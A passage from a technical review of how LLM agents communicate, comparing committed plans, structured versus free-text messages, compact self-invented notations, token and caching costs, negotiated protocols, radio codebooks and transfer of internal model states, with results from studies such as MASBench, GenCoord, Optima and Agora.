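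In the closest test of a longer agreement, Zhu and colleagues compared agents that committed to several steps with agents that decided again after collecting their materials. They trained 0.8B models for each approach and tested them on four kinds of task absent from training.

| Measure | Several steps at once | One stage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Decisions per task | 1.98 | 2.91 |
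| Training examples | 1,920 | 2,880 |

The longer commitments worked better even though those models had fewer training examples. The extra chances to make a mistake when an agent makes more decisions explain only part of the gap. If every decision carried the same risk as in the multistep version, making 2.91 decisions instead of 1.98 would lower success only to about 97%. The decision in the middle of the task must have been harder for the small model than the others.

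The agents skipped a decision about the sender's own next move, which saved model calls but not necessarily messages. Both approaches scored 100% on two of the four task families, so the advantage came entirely from the other two. A fixed rule given the correct division of work scored 100% on all four. For tasks this predictable, a designer who can supply the right division of work doesn't need a model to write the commitment.

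### When the plan has to change

Before GenCoord's agents exchange any messages, they already share a library of skills and, in the main tests, an outline of the possible tasks. For each kind of task, the sender chooses between only two possible divisions of work. In one version, the small model wrote just a code for its choice, and a program expanded the code into a full request. This took 19 output tokens instead of 79 and worked equally well.

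The small 0.8B models' success on the main tests didn't carry over to a test where they had to supply more of the plan themselves. In this test, only the sender had the outline. Receivers completed all 456 tasks when a program wrote the request, but when the models had to write it, they produced a complete proposal only 43.1% of the time. They had not trained on this kind of input, so further training might help.

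GenCoord's tests also involved only two agents. Messages always arrived, and nothing outside the agents' control changed. These conditions clearly favor longer commitments. Suppose instead that each step brought a 2% chance of an event that upsets the plan, such as someone locking a door. A 5-step plan would go undisturbed 90% of the time, but a 20-step plan only 67%. The longer plan could still be better if revising it took little work, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much work revision takes.

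Revising a plan after work has begun is probably harder than answering a counteroffer. If A has already turned the planks into a table, it can't switch to handing over planks. GenCoord has no procedure for revising a plan at that stage, and the trial ends if a handover fails. STEAM's requirement that agents announce problems and its search for replacements would fill much of this gap. A designer could list with each commitment the events that would cancel it, and require an agent that notices one to tell its partner. For example, if A found the kitchen locked, it would tell B, so B wouldn't wait for a table that A can't deliver.

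## Do structured messages beat free dialogue?

GenCoord's compact notation cut the time its agents took to agree, but JSON with the same fields saved almost no time. Fixing the fields of a message therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over free dialogue. A test should check whether a team using structured messages completes more tasks, or completes them sooner, than a team using free dialogue when both have the same information and the same total cost.

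Experimenters can easily violate both conditions by accident. If a program shows the structured team which facts a partner lacks, the team may win because of that information rather than its message fields. The comparison also has to count private reasoning, rereading and retries, because a team can shorten its messages by doing more work before it sends them.

Structure might help because required fields make agents less likely to omit information, and a field that accepts only yes or no prevents vague replies. But labels and brackets use tokens, and agents can't use a closed schema to report information its designer didn't foresee. Models may also reason less well when they have to follow a format while working out what to say, which researchers have debated since 2024.

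### Whether formats impair reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked five models to solve problems and answer either in ordinary prose or in formats such as JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 76.0% of the time in prose and 49.3% when the prompt specified JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. LLaMA-3-8B dropped from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for JSON without specifying the fields, its accuracy was only about one point lower than in prose.

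Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the model answered before it had worked anything out. A designer can prevent this by fixing the field order. With a newer mode that guarantees the schema, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1% on the letter puzzles, compared with 83.1% in prose, but 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in prose. JSON also did about as well as prose, and sometimes better, when the model had to choose from a list, such as possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped there by excluding answers that weren't on the list.

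The prompts were another problem. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, points out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. When Kurt reran three of the tests on LLaMA-3-8B with better prompts, structured output scored higher on each, by 1, 4 and 3 percentage points. Kurt works for .txt, which develops software for structured output, and the gains are small. The 4-point gain was on the letter test, which has 150 questions, so it amounts to six questions. The rerun is better evidence that structured output does no harm when the prompts are good than that it helps.

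Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) separated the effect of asking a model for a format from the effect of enforcing it with software that blocks any token that would break the rules. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems, with reasoning mode off. On average, the models answered 61.5% of the problems correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. The request alone therefore caused about 70% of the drop in accuracy.

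The structured answers were shorter than the free ones 71% of the time, and right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed most, whether the answer became longer or shorter. The models seem to have worked through less of the problem when they had to follow a format. Letting them reason freely first and then format the result in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy but roughly doubled the tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines both steps in one response. The model writes freely until it produces an agreed trigger, and software enforces the format only after that.

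Newer closed models mostly avoid the problem. When only the prompt specified the format, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5. When software enforced XML, however, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters can also put a wrong answer in a valid schema.

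These experiments all test a single model solving a problem inside a format. Robot A does no mathematics when it reports where the box is, and filling in a field for the room is more like choosing from a list, where formats did well. The experiments also have no reader who might benefit from a clearer message. The narrower lesson for teams is that an agent should do its reasoning before it fills in the fields, which is how PACT already works.

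### Split evidence in MASBench

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different Chu from Chu and Shen) compares free and structured messages between agents that each see only part of the situation. Its tasks fall into three categories, called Reasoning, Scheduling and Game. It measures communication cost as the number of tokens in messages, excluding private reasoning and everything the agents read.

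In Reasoning, Chu and colleagues divide documents between two agents, who then answer a question about them. The 300 questions are modelled on HotpotQA but set largely in invented worlds, so the models can't answer from memory. The free team talks in ordinary language. The structured team sends messages of one to four short lines, each tagged as a question, a reply or a final answer. The score is F1, as in PACT's tests.

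| Model | Free: F1 | Free: message tokens | Structured: F1 | Structured: message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 1,261 | 33.5 | 530 |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 | 567 | 49.7 | 155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 | 589 | 55.5 | 324 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.4 | 716 | 55.2 | 208 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 | 382 | 59.2 | 161 |

Structuring the messages cut their token count by 45% to 73% and raised F1 by 0.8 to 7.4 points. Most of Gemini's gain came from the harder third of the questions, where its score rose from 33.8 to 48.5. Gemini scored slightly lower on the easier questions with structured messages.

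One logged pair of runs suggests where some of the gain comes from. The agents had to say which of two fictional authors had won more awards. In the free run, the first agent found no awards for one of them in its own documents, named the other, and ended the conversation before its partner had said anything. In the structured run, it asked its partner, learned of four more awards, and answered correctly. But the structured prompt, as Chu and colleagues describe it, requires a question in the first message and forbids a final answer there. A free team with the same rule would also have had to hear from its partner, even without tags.

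### Scheduling a meeting

In Scheduling, five agents with private calendars have up to five rounds to find a 20-minute slot when all of them are free. Between two and five such slots exist over five days. There are 200 problems and three versions of the team:

- In the basic version, agents read their own lists of busy times and negotiate in ordinary language.
- The version with memory gives each agent a list of its free times and keeps a shared record of which slots the team has proposed and rejected.
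- The structured version has the same memory, and its agents send JSON in three phases. They name the parts of the week that suit them best, propose exact slots, and vote 1 or 0 on every proposal.

| Model | Basic | With memory | With memory and structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% (1,116) | 2% (1,763) | 42% (2,942) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% (999) | 36.5% (1,805) | 62.5% (933) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% (418) | 38% (572) | 63% (905) |
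| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% (515) | 40% (1,168) | 63.5% (1,044) |

The numbers in brackets are message tokens. Adding structure to memory raised success by 23.5 to 40 points, far too much to be chance. It increased message tokens for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek and reduced them for Gemini and Qwen-Plus. Three of the four models used more message tokens than they did with the basic version.

GPT-5-nano's increase is uncertain. On a random 30% of the problems, the same structured team averaged 1,150 message tokens instead of 2,942, while the other three models' averages hardly changed. If the lower figure is right, GPT-5-nano used fewer tokens with structure than with memory alone.

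The phases could explain much of the higher success rate, because they let the team check many slots at once. Suppose each proposed slot has a 5% chance of suiting everyone, independently of the others. A team that checks three slots has a 14% chance of finding one that works, and a team that checks fifteen has a 54% chance. In one logged run, the structured team voted on fifteen candidates in its third round and found a slot. Agents could follow the same procedure in ordinary sentences.

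The same problem also shows a benefit of the structured form itself. The team with memory had found a slot that suited everyone, and four members had voted yes. The fifth replied with only the day and time, so the team didn't count the reply as a yes and ran out of rounds. A field that accepts only 1 or 0 would have forced a clear vote.

### Choosing a receiver in a grid game

In Game, four to eight agents have 50 rounds to collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can send one message per round to one teammate within range. The score is a percentage of what a conventional planner achieves when it can see the whole map, averaged over five runs on each of 100 maps.

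Chu and colleagues varied two things. With random routing, an agent sends a message every round that it has a teammate in range, and a program picks the receiver at random. With a gate, the model first decides whether to send anything and then picks the receiver. In either case, the message can be a free sentence or a structured record. The structured form might look like this:

```
STATE: id=A; loc=(2,14); carry=none; goal=explore; action=RIGHT
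OBS: warehouse at (3,15); room for sand=8, stone=20
MSG: You can unload your sand at this warehouse.
```

All the agents kept a memory of what they had seen and heard. The table gives scores, with message tokens in brackets.

| Model | No messages | Random, free | Random, structured | Gate, free | Gate, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 53.9 (5,897) | 56.4 (3,417) | 59.0 (3,916) | 60.7 (2,105) |
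| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 26.3 (3,081) | 27.5 (2,683) | 28.6 (1,984) | 30.4 (1,592) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.1 | 54.2 (3,581) | 56.4 (3,312) | 59.0 (2,527) | 60.1 (1,857) |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 53.2 (4,927) | 57.4 (3,787) | 59.8 (3,548) | 62.1 (2,167) |

For every model, teams scored higher with gated free text than with structured messages sent to random teammates. Compared with free text sent to random teammates, adding the gate alone raised scores by an average of 4.7 points, and adding structure alone raised them by 2.5. For teams that already had the gate, adding structure raised scores by 1.7 points. That gain is small but probably real, since it appeared for all four models on both map sizes.

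Part of the gate's advantage may come from guidance on content. Its prompt includes instructions to identify one useful fact before deciding whether to send, and to avoid repeated facts and general status reports. The agents with random routing did not get these instructions. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of deciding whether to speak from the effect of choosing a receiver.

The savings look different when Chu and colleagues count every token that the model generates while deciding on and writing messages, including the ones it never sends. Adding structure then changes the cost as follows:

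| Model | Gate: tokens sent | Gate: tokens generated | Random: tokens sent | Random: tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −46% | −64% | −42% | −21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −20% | −3% | −13% | +17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −27% | −1% | −8% | +24% |
| Qwen-Plus | −39% | −17% | −23% | −4% |

For Gemini and DeepSeek, structured messages saved almost no tokens with the gate and used more than free text without it. GPT-5-nano's 64% is hard to interpret because that team generated fewer tokens on the large maps than on the small ones, while every other team generated more. The gate also adds overhead. With free text, GPT-5-nano sent a third fewer tokens with the gate than with random routing but generated 15% more.

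### Three formats in MAS-PromptBench

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compares three message formats in teams of agents running on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning mode off. The first is free text. The second is semi-structured, with labelled slots for things like status, evidence and confidence that agents fill in with ordinary language. The third is structured, putting similar information into JSON and limiting some values to a fixed set. The tasks are HotpotQA, where agents search Wikipedia, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, each with four ways of arranging the team.

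The study's main subject is prompt optimisation, in which software rewrites the agents' instructions to improve their results. One optimiser, MAS-GEPA, has a larger model read records of earlier attempts and revise one agent's prompt at a time. The other, MAS-MIPRO, tries combinations of new instructions and worked examples. The average scores were:

| Prompts | Free | Semi-structured | Structured |
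|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| After MAS-GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| After MAS-MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi report that optimising prompts helped more when messages were more structured. From the least to the most structured format, the gains were 1.6, 2.4 and 4.3 points with MAS-GEPA, and 0.1, 4.8 and 6.3 points with MAS-MIPRO. Each gain compares new prompts with old ones in the same format, so it shows how much better prompts help that format, not how the format compares with free text. Structured messages did worst with the initial prompts, were still slightly behind free text after MAS-GEPA, and were ahead only after MAS-MIPRO.

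A single result also accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 points in the last comparison. In teams where every agent could message every other, MAS-MIPRO raised the structured HotpotQA score from 28 to 48. This gain may show that a model needs worked examples to use an unfamiliar format well, but one result isn't enough to establish that.

In one of the four arrangements, the agents answer independently and then vote without sending any messages, so it serves as an accidental control. Its average score still dropped from 22 with the free format to 17 with the structured one, compared with an average drop of 2.7 points in the three arrangements with messages. Worse communication therefore can't explain all of the initial disadvantage of structure. The format may have disturbed the agents' own reasoning, as Lee and colleagues found with other small Qwen models, or the drop may be due to chance.

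The comparison covers only accuracy, but the printed examples show that structure doesn't always save tokens. In free text, an agent reports in three sentences that two film directors are both American. The JSON version of the same facts is considerably longer because it adds a confidence level, a next step and a list of reasoning steps. MASBench's structured messages were short partly because the agents were prompted to keep them short.

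### What changed besides the form

In MASBench's Reasoning task, only the structured team's prompt included instructions to keep messages very concise and avoid restating the question. The free team's prompt had no instruction about length. This difference probably explains a large part of the saving, since models tend to write at length when given no limit. A designer could add the same instructions to a free-text team's prompt in one sentence.

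The token count also includes different text for the two teams. Suppose each agent writes 140 tokens of reasoning and 60 tokens of information per turn. In the free team, the partner receives all 200, and they all count as communication. In the structured team, software forwards only the 60 inside the message block, so the count falls by 70% even though the agent writes just as much. The partner does have less to read, but that is because the reasoning stays private, not because of the tags. GPT-5-nano reasons privately in both teams, so its 73% reduction more likely comes from the request for brevity.

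In Game, the structured team has better information when it writes. Its prompt lists facts from the agent's records that the message could use, whereas the free team's prompt contains little beyond the teammate's position and, with the gate, one selected fact. For the structured team, a program also fills in the sender's position and load, attaches a supporting fact, and rejects messages with invented coordinates or quantities. The receiver's software can read the fixed fields directly into memory, but it may need another model call to extract facts from a free sentence. These features are useful, and fixed fields make some of them easier to build, but the experiment compares free text with all of them together rather than with message structure alone.

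A weak baseline can make any message format look good. In Scheduling, the basic team's instructions were to propose a random slot that suited them, while the structured team's instructions included how to check a slot against a free interval and examples of common mistakes. Free-text teams can also improve without a schema. *LLawCo* has a model derive up to five rules, such as "Talk when necessary", from its failures, and then trains the agents to follow them. Across four models, this raised success by an average of 4.5% on a household benchmark with dialogue and 6.8% on TDW-MAT, compared with the best earlier open-source systems for communicating agents.

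Dividing the score by the number of message tokens can also mislead. MASBench defines communication efficiency as the score per 1,000 message tokens. On the easier scheduling problems, DeepSeek's team succeeded 45% of the time with memory and 74% of the time with structure, but its efficiency was slightly higher with memory (88.8 versus 88.1).

### How to test the form alone

A fair test would change only the form of the message. In *Beyond Frameworks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and token use both depend on who directs a discussion, who takes part, the order in which they speak and how the team summarises its history. The structured team and the free-dialogue team should therefore take the same turns, keep the same history and have the same private space for reasoning. If the structured team votes or has a program check its facts, the free-dialogue team should too.

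For MASBench's Reasoning task, an experimenter could compare four arrangements:

- The structured team uses its tags as before.
- A team with matched content writes plain sentences, and its prompt asks for the same things: questions about missing evidence, brief replies, and a final answer only after the partner has spoken.
- A team with a plain instruction talks freely under the same turn rules, but its prompt asks it to be brief and precise.
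- A single agent receives all the documents and may use as many tokens as a whole team.

If the team with matched content does as well as the structured team, the tags add nothing, and the benefit comes from telling agents what to say. If the plain instruction is enough, the designer doesn't need a schema for this task. Comparing the team with a single agent shows whether the team is worth having. If the single agent does better, the designer should put the documents together where privacy and distance allow it, instead of improving the messages.

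GenCoord's JSON version comes closest to a control that keeps message content the same. But GenCoord doesn't test free text alone, because its dialogue team also had to write a structured agreement.

An experimenter could give every arrangement the same token budget, covering everything it reads and writes, including private reasoning and failed attempts, and stop it when the budget runs out. Repeating this at several budgets would show whether structure helps only when tokens are scarce. In tasks where messages take time, such as C-WAH, the budget should be counted in steps instead of tokens.

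The test also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates near p, at the usual standard of significance, each team needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

tasks. With success rates near 50%, a difference of 25 points takes 64 tasks, and a difference of 5 points takes 1,600. MASBench's 200 scheduling problems are plenty for the gains it found there. Its 300 reasoning questions may be too few for the smaller gains, especially once a better free-text team has narrowed the gap. Giving both teams the same tasks and comparing them one by one usually reduces the number needed.

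The table below lists what each comparison changed and found. For PACT, it shows the comparison with Chain of Agents.

| Study | Task | Models | What varied | Task result | Cost result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | One model answering reasoning and classification problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of 2024 | Prose, JSON, XML or YAML | Often worse at reasoning, similar or better at classification | Not compared |
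| Kurt | Three of the same reasoning tests | LLaMA-3-8B | Free or structured output, with better prompts | Structured 1 to 4 points higher | Not compared |
| Lee and colleagues | One model answering mathematics, science and logic problems | Six open and four closed models | Free text or four formats, requested or enforced | Open models lost 1 to 9 points; three newer closed models gained 1 to 3 when the format was only requested | Reformatting in a second call roughly doubled tokens |
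| Chu and colleagues, Reasoning | Two agents with split evidence | Five, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen-Plus | Tags, brevity, turn rules and private space | F1 up 0.8 to 7.4 points | Message tokens down 45% to 73% |
| Chu and colleagues, Scheduling | Five agents with private calendars | GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen-Plus | JSON, phases and voting, added to memory | Success up 23.5 to 40 points | Message tokens up for two models, down for two |
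| Chu and colleagues, Game | Four to eight agents collecting resources | The same four | Fixed fields, program-filled facts and fact checks, added to a gate | Score up 1.1 to 2.3 points | Tokens sent down 20% to 46%; tokens generated down 1% to 64% |
| Bai and Shi | Questions answered from Wikipedia, and programming | Qwen3.5-9B | Three formats, before and after prompt optimisation | Structured 3.2 points lower before; 0.7 lower or 2.8 higher after | Not compared |
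| PACT | Two agents with split evidence | Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B | Three-field records or Chain of Agents | F1 up 1.3 to 7.3 points | Total tokens down 8% to 18% |
| GenCoord | Two agents crafting in Minecraft | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Compact notation, JSON or dialogue | All completed every one of 128 tasks | Median time to agreement 2.27, 7.07 and 7.13 seconds |

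## Should agents use a shorter notation of their own?

A designer who writes a compact notation by hand, as GenCoord's designers did, has to know in advance what the agents will need to express. The agents could instead work out a notation themselves. A designer can prompt a model to choose a shorter format or reward it during training for writing less, or two agents can negotiate a format while they work. Each approach has cut costs in some tests. But text with fewer characters can use more tokens, and a shorter conversation saves nothing if the agents stop before finishing the job.

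### Asking a model to pick a format

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Natural Language*, add one instruction to an agent's prompt, telling it to choose a format other than ordinary language that suits the task. Their method, AutoForm, needs no training. They tested it on pairs of agents that each held part of the text needed to answer a question. The tokens per conversation, first in ordinary language and then with AutoForm, were:

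| Questions from | GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | Two GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 282 → 255 | 238 → 146 |
| HotpotQA | 346 → 94 | 145 → 115 |
| NarrativeQA | 178 → 119 | 241 → 142 |

The answers were at least as good in all six comparisons. The largest saving, 73%, was so large mainly because the ordinary-language messages it was measured against were wordy. Two GPT-4 agents used only 145 tokens for the same questions in ordinary language. GPT-4 spoke first in the mixed pairs in these comparisons. When GPT-3.5 spoke first instead, the savings were similar but the answers were sometimes slightly worse.

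The formats the agents chose resembled KQML. A message might begin with "@" and the receiver's name, followed by a label such as "ContextCheck" and a few words of content. But when Chen and colleagues told two GPT-4 agents to use a KQML-style format, the agents used 314 tokens per HotpotQA question, more than twice as many as in ordinary language. AutoForm therefore saved tokens by leaving words out, not by adding labels.

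An agent can leave out too much. In one logged example, two agents called Emily and Fiona had to decide whether two film-makers were both American. In ordinary language, Emily said that one was French and asked about the other, so Fiona could answer correctly straight away. With AutoForm, Emily asked for the second film-maker's nationality without saying that the other was French. Fiona replied that he was American and wrongly concluded that both were. They then needed several more messages to notice and resolve the disagreement.

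AutoForm has done worse with smaller models. *Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, retested it with Llama 3 8B on eight benchmarks. AutoForm used 20% to 87% fewer tokens than free debate but scored lower on all eight, by 0.2 to 18.8 points. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried it in debates between three copies of Llama-3.2-1B. The agents used 1,718 tokens per question with AutoForm and 1,247 in ordinary language, and were about equally accurate. A weak model may write more when prompted to invent a format.

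### Rewarding brevity in training

Optima is also the name of a training method that teaches a model to be brief. One model plays both agents, which hold several conversations about each training problem. A program then scores each conversation:

R = R_task − λ_token × R_token + λ_loss / R_loss.

R_task measures success, and R_token is the conversation's length divided by that of the longest conversation about the same problem. R_loss measures how improbable the text is under the original model, so the last term rewards messages that still read like normal language. The two λs are weights.

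Suppose the weight on length is 0.5, and ignore the readability term. A correct conversation of 500 tokens, the longest in its group, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct one of 100 tokens scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and a wrong one of 50 tokens scores 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. With these weights, the agents gain by saying less only if they still get the answer right.

The best conversations become training examples, and the process repeats with the improved model. In some versions, the model also learns from pairs of replies to the same conversation, one of which led to a better score. Chen and colleagues first prompted the model to use formats such as JSON and lists, to give it a variety of styles to learn from. They kept the best conversations and deleted the format instructions, so the model learned to write that way without being asked.

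On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the evidence split between two Llama 3 8B agents, the trained team reached an F1 of 74.2 using 55 tokens, while an untrained team in free debate reached 25.9 using 544. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training cut tokens by two thirds but barely changed accuracy. Better communication may explain only part of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because trained models also learn to give short final answers, which score higher on F1. A team trained only for task success would be a fairer comparison.

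A designer needs access to the model's weights to use this method. Training took up to 12 hours on eight A100 processors for most tasks, so it makes sense only for a team that will do similar work many times. The more recent *Agent-GSPO* (2025) keeps the idea but changes the training to reinforcement learning, with a reward that takes communication into account. But He and colleagues point out that designers can remove much of the redundancy in messages without any training, so a better prompt is worth trying first.

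### Negotiating a routine

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, present Agora, which lets agents agree on a format during their work. In their example, Alice manages bookings for guided tours and Bob supplies weather forecasts:

1. Alice asks for a forecast in ordinary language. Bob's model reads the question, looks up the answer and writes a reply.
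2. After several such exchanges, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of their future messages. Alice will send a place and a date, and Bob will return the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather.
3. Each agent's model writes a program, or routine, to handle its side of the exchange.
4. The routines now exchange the data, and each request includes a code that identifies the document. If a routine fails, the agents return to ordinary language.

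With Agora, negotiating the document and writing the routines cost $0.043, while each exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020, so the routines pay for themselves by the third exchange. In a network of 100 agents running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in ordinary language. The saving grew over time because agents could reuse documents that others had negotiated.

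This saving comes mostly from avoiding model calls rather than from shortening messages. A routine can send or answer a request without a model having to read or write anything. This works for requests that recur in a predictable form. Robot B could use a routine to add the medicine box to its map, but it would still need its model to work out what to do about a locked kitchen.

### Why shorter text can cost more

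A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has one token for a common word but may need two or three for an unusual symbol. Each vendor has its own tokenizer, so the same notation can take fewer tokens for one model than for another. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, Lee (2026) wrote 198 messages in both English and a compressed notation, and counted their tokens for models from six vendors. Overall, the compressed versions used 9.5% fewer tokens than the English ones for DeepSeek's model but 5.6% more for Anthropic's.

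The choice of notation made a large difference. One that relied on unusual symbols used 18% fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's model but 14% more with Anthropic's. A plainer one, which separated fields with vertical bars, used 14% to 24% fewer for every vendor. JSON used 9% to 16% more tokens than English for all six vendors. The messages came from a few templates full of numbers, so these percentages may not hold for other text. Designers can easily count the tokens in their own messages before adopting a notation.

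A compact notation can also fail when software has to read it. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested two replacements for JSON in agents that call software tools, using five configurations of open models on four benchmarks. TOON drops most brackets and quotation marks and writes lists as tables. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then gives only the values.

When the models only read the new formats, TOON cut total tokens by 2% to 18%, and TRON by up to 27%. However, the model that saved 27%, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, also lost 14 percentage points of accuracy. When the models also wrote their tool calls in the new formats, Qwen3-32B used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON in three of its four tests. Software can't run a call it can't parse, so after each failure the model has to reason and write the call again.

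Even rare failures can cancel the saving. Suppose a compact call saves 40 tokens, and a failed one makes the model reread a 5,000-token prompt and write another 300 tokens. The saving disappears once about 0.75% of calls fail (40 / 5,300). Kutschka and Geiger didn't test the strongest closed models, which may fail less often. Failures should also matter less when the receiver is a language model, which can often understand a slightly malformed message.

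An agent that rewrites old messages in a shorter notation can lose the discount for cached text. Suppose its history is 10,000 tokens long and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Resending the history then costs as much as 1,000 new tokens per call. If the agent shortens the history to 6,000 tokens, it pays full price for all 6,000 on the next call and the equivalent of 600 on each later call. It pays for an extra 5,000 tokens at first and saves 400 on each later call, so it needs 13 later calls to save money overall. It can avoid this loss by using the notation only for new messages.

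### Two organisations with separate bills

When agents belong to different organisations, neither side can install software on the other's computers, and each pays its own vendor. A notation can therefore lower the total bill but raise one side's. Lee models what one party pays to read its input on a given turn as

p × [(1 − h) × old + new] + c × h × old,

where "old" is the number of tokens in the conversation so far, "new" is the number in the latest message, and h is the probability that the old text is in the cache. The normal price is p, and the cached price is c. All of these can differ between the two parties, including the token counts.

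The parties also have to pay for the negotiation. For each of them, the number of turns needed to recover that cost is

N* = C_neg / (δ − v × C_repair),

where C_neg is the party's cost of negotiating, δ is its saving per turn, v is the probability of a malformed message, and C_repair is the cost of fixing one. If repairs cost as much as the notation saves, or more, the party never recovers its costs.

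Lee had two agents negotiate a simulated software purchase, bargaining over the number of users, price, contract length, support level and start date. There were 1,440 possible deals, but in a third of the planned cases none was acceptable to both sides. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4-nano bargained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning off. They communicated in English, in a compact schema that they negotiated first, or in one that Lee supplied.

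For party A, negotiating the schema cost $0.513 per thousand conversations. An English turn cost A about $0.143 per thousand, and the supplied schema made turns 5.1% cheaper, a saving of $0.0073. Leaving out repairs,

N* = 0.513 / 0.0073 ≈ 70 turns.

Party B would need about 55 turns to recover its costs. English conversations averaged only 17.6 turns, so neither party would recover its costs in a conversation of that length. Heavy caching lowered B's figure to about 20 turns at best, which is still above that average.

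Even the 5.1% may overstate the schema's effect. Later turns use more tokens because the agents have more history to reread. Conversations with the supplied schema were shorter on average, so their average turn would have used fewer tokens for that reason alone.

| | English | Negotiated schema | Supplied schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 118 | 135 | 112 |
| Deals reached | 1 | 9 | 0 |
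| Ended in impasse | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| Average turns | 17.6 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Cost per thousand conversations | $7.35 | $3.79 | $4.99 |

The agents agreed on a schema in 121 of 135 conversations but on a purchase in only 9. These conversations cost 52% as much as the ones in English, mostly because the agents gave up sooner. When an acceptable deal existed, 78% of the conversations with a negotiated schema ended in impasse, compared with 51% of those in English. After an impasse, the buyer still has no software and will have to pay for another attempt, so the lower bill isn't a saving.

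This doesn't show that a compact notation ruins negotiations, since the English agents reached only one deal. The cost per deal was lower with a negotiated schema, but one English success is too few for a useful comparison. An agreed deal can also be a bad one. The task was too hard for these models without reasoning, and a better test would use one that agents can usually finish in English.

The results also varied with the pair of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.7 Flash agreed on a schema 98.5% of the time, but two copies of GPT-5.4-nano did so only 23% of the time. With 90% of the history cached, Claude's side cost 34% less than in English, while Qwen's side cost 7% more. Qwen should therefore have refused the schema if its owner cared only about cost.

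### Codes for radio links

Robots that communicate by radio may be limited by the number of bits they can send. Yi and Liang (2026), in *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each one. Robots that move objects together need far fewer words. With a codebook of 64 entries, each code takes 6 bits, so a message of five codes takes 30 bits, while an ordinary message of 20 tokens takes 340.

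In their system, the robots share a codebook, rules for combining its codes, and some examples. One model converts an ordinary message into codes, and the receiver's model converts it back. Yi and Liang report that this greatly reduced the number of bits sent in an object-carrying task without making the team less efficient. The codes save radio capacity, but the conversions add work for the models. They would be useful on a weak radio link but not in C-WAH, where every message takes one step whatever its length. People can still read the messages if they have the codebook.

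### Sending internal states

Agents can also communicate without writing text. A model converts the text it reads into large arrays of numbers, and another copy of the same model can use those numbers directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen systems that do this. Some send the numbers for only a few tokens, while others send the model's whole key-value cache, which is its stored record of what it has read. The sender can then skip writing some or all of the message, and the receiver can avoid processing it again.

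The transfer saves time only if

time saved > setup + S / B + alignment + insertion,

where S is the amount of data and B is the speed of the connection. The last two terms are the time needed to convert the numbers for the receiver's model and to load them. The amount of data can be very large. For Llama 3 8B at its usual precision, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few kilobytes. Sending the cache takes about a second over a gigabit network, but only thousandths of a second over the fast links inside a server.

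This approach needs access to both models' internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide. It is simplest when both agents run the same model. Different models represent the same text with different numbers, so a designer usually has to train a converter between them.

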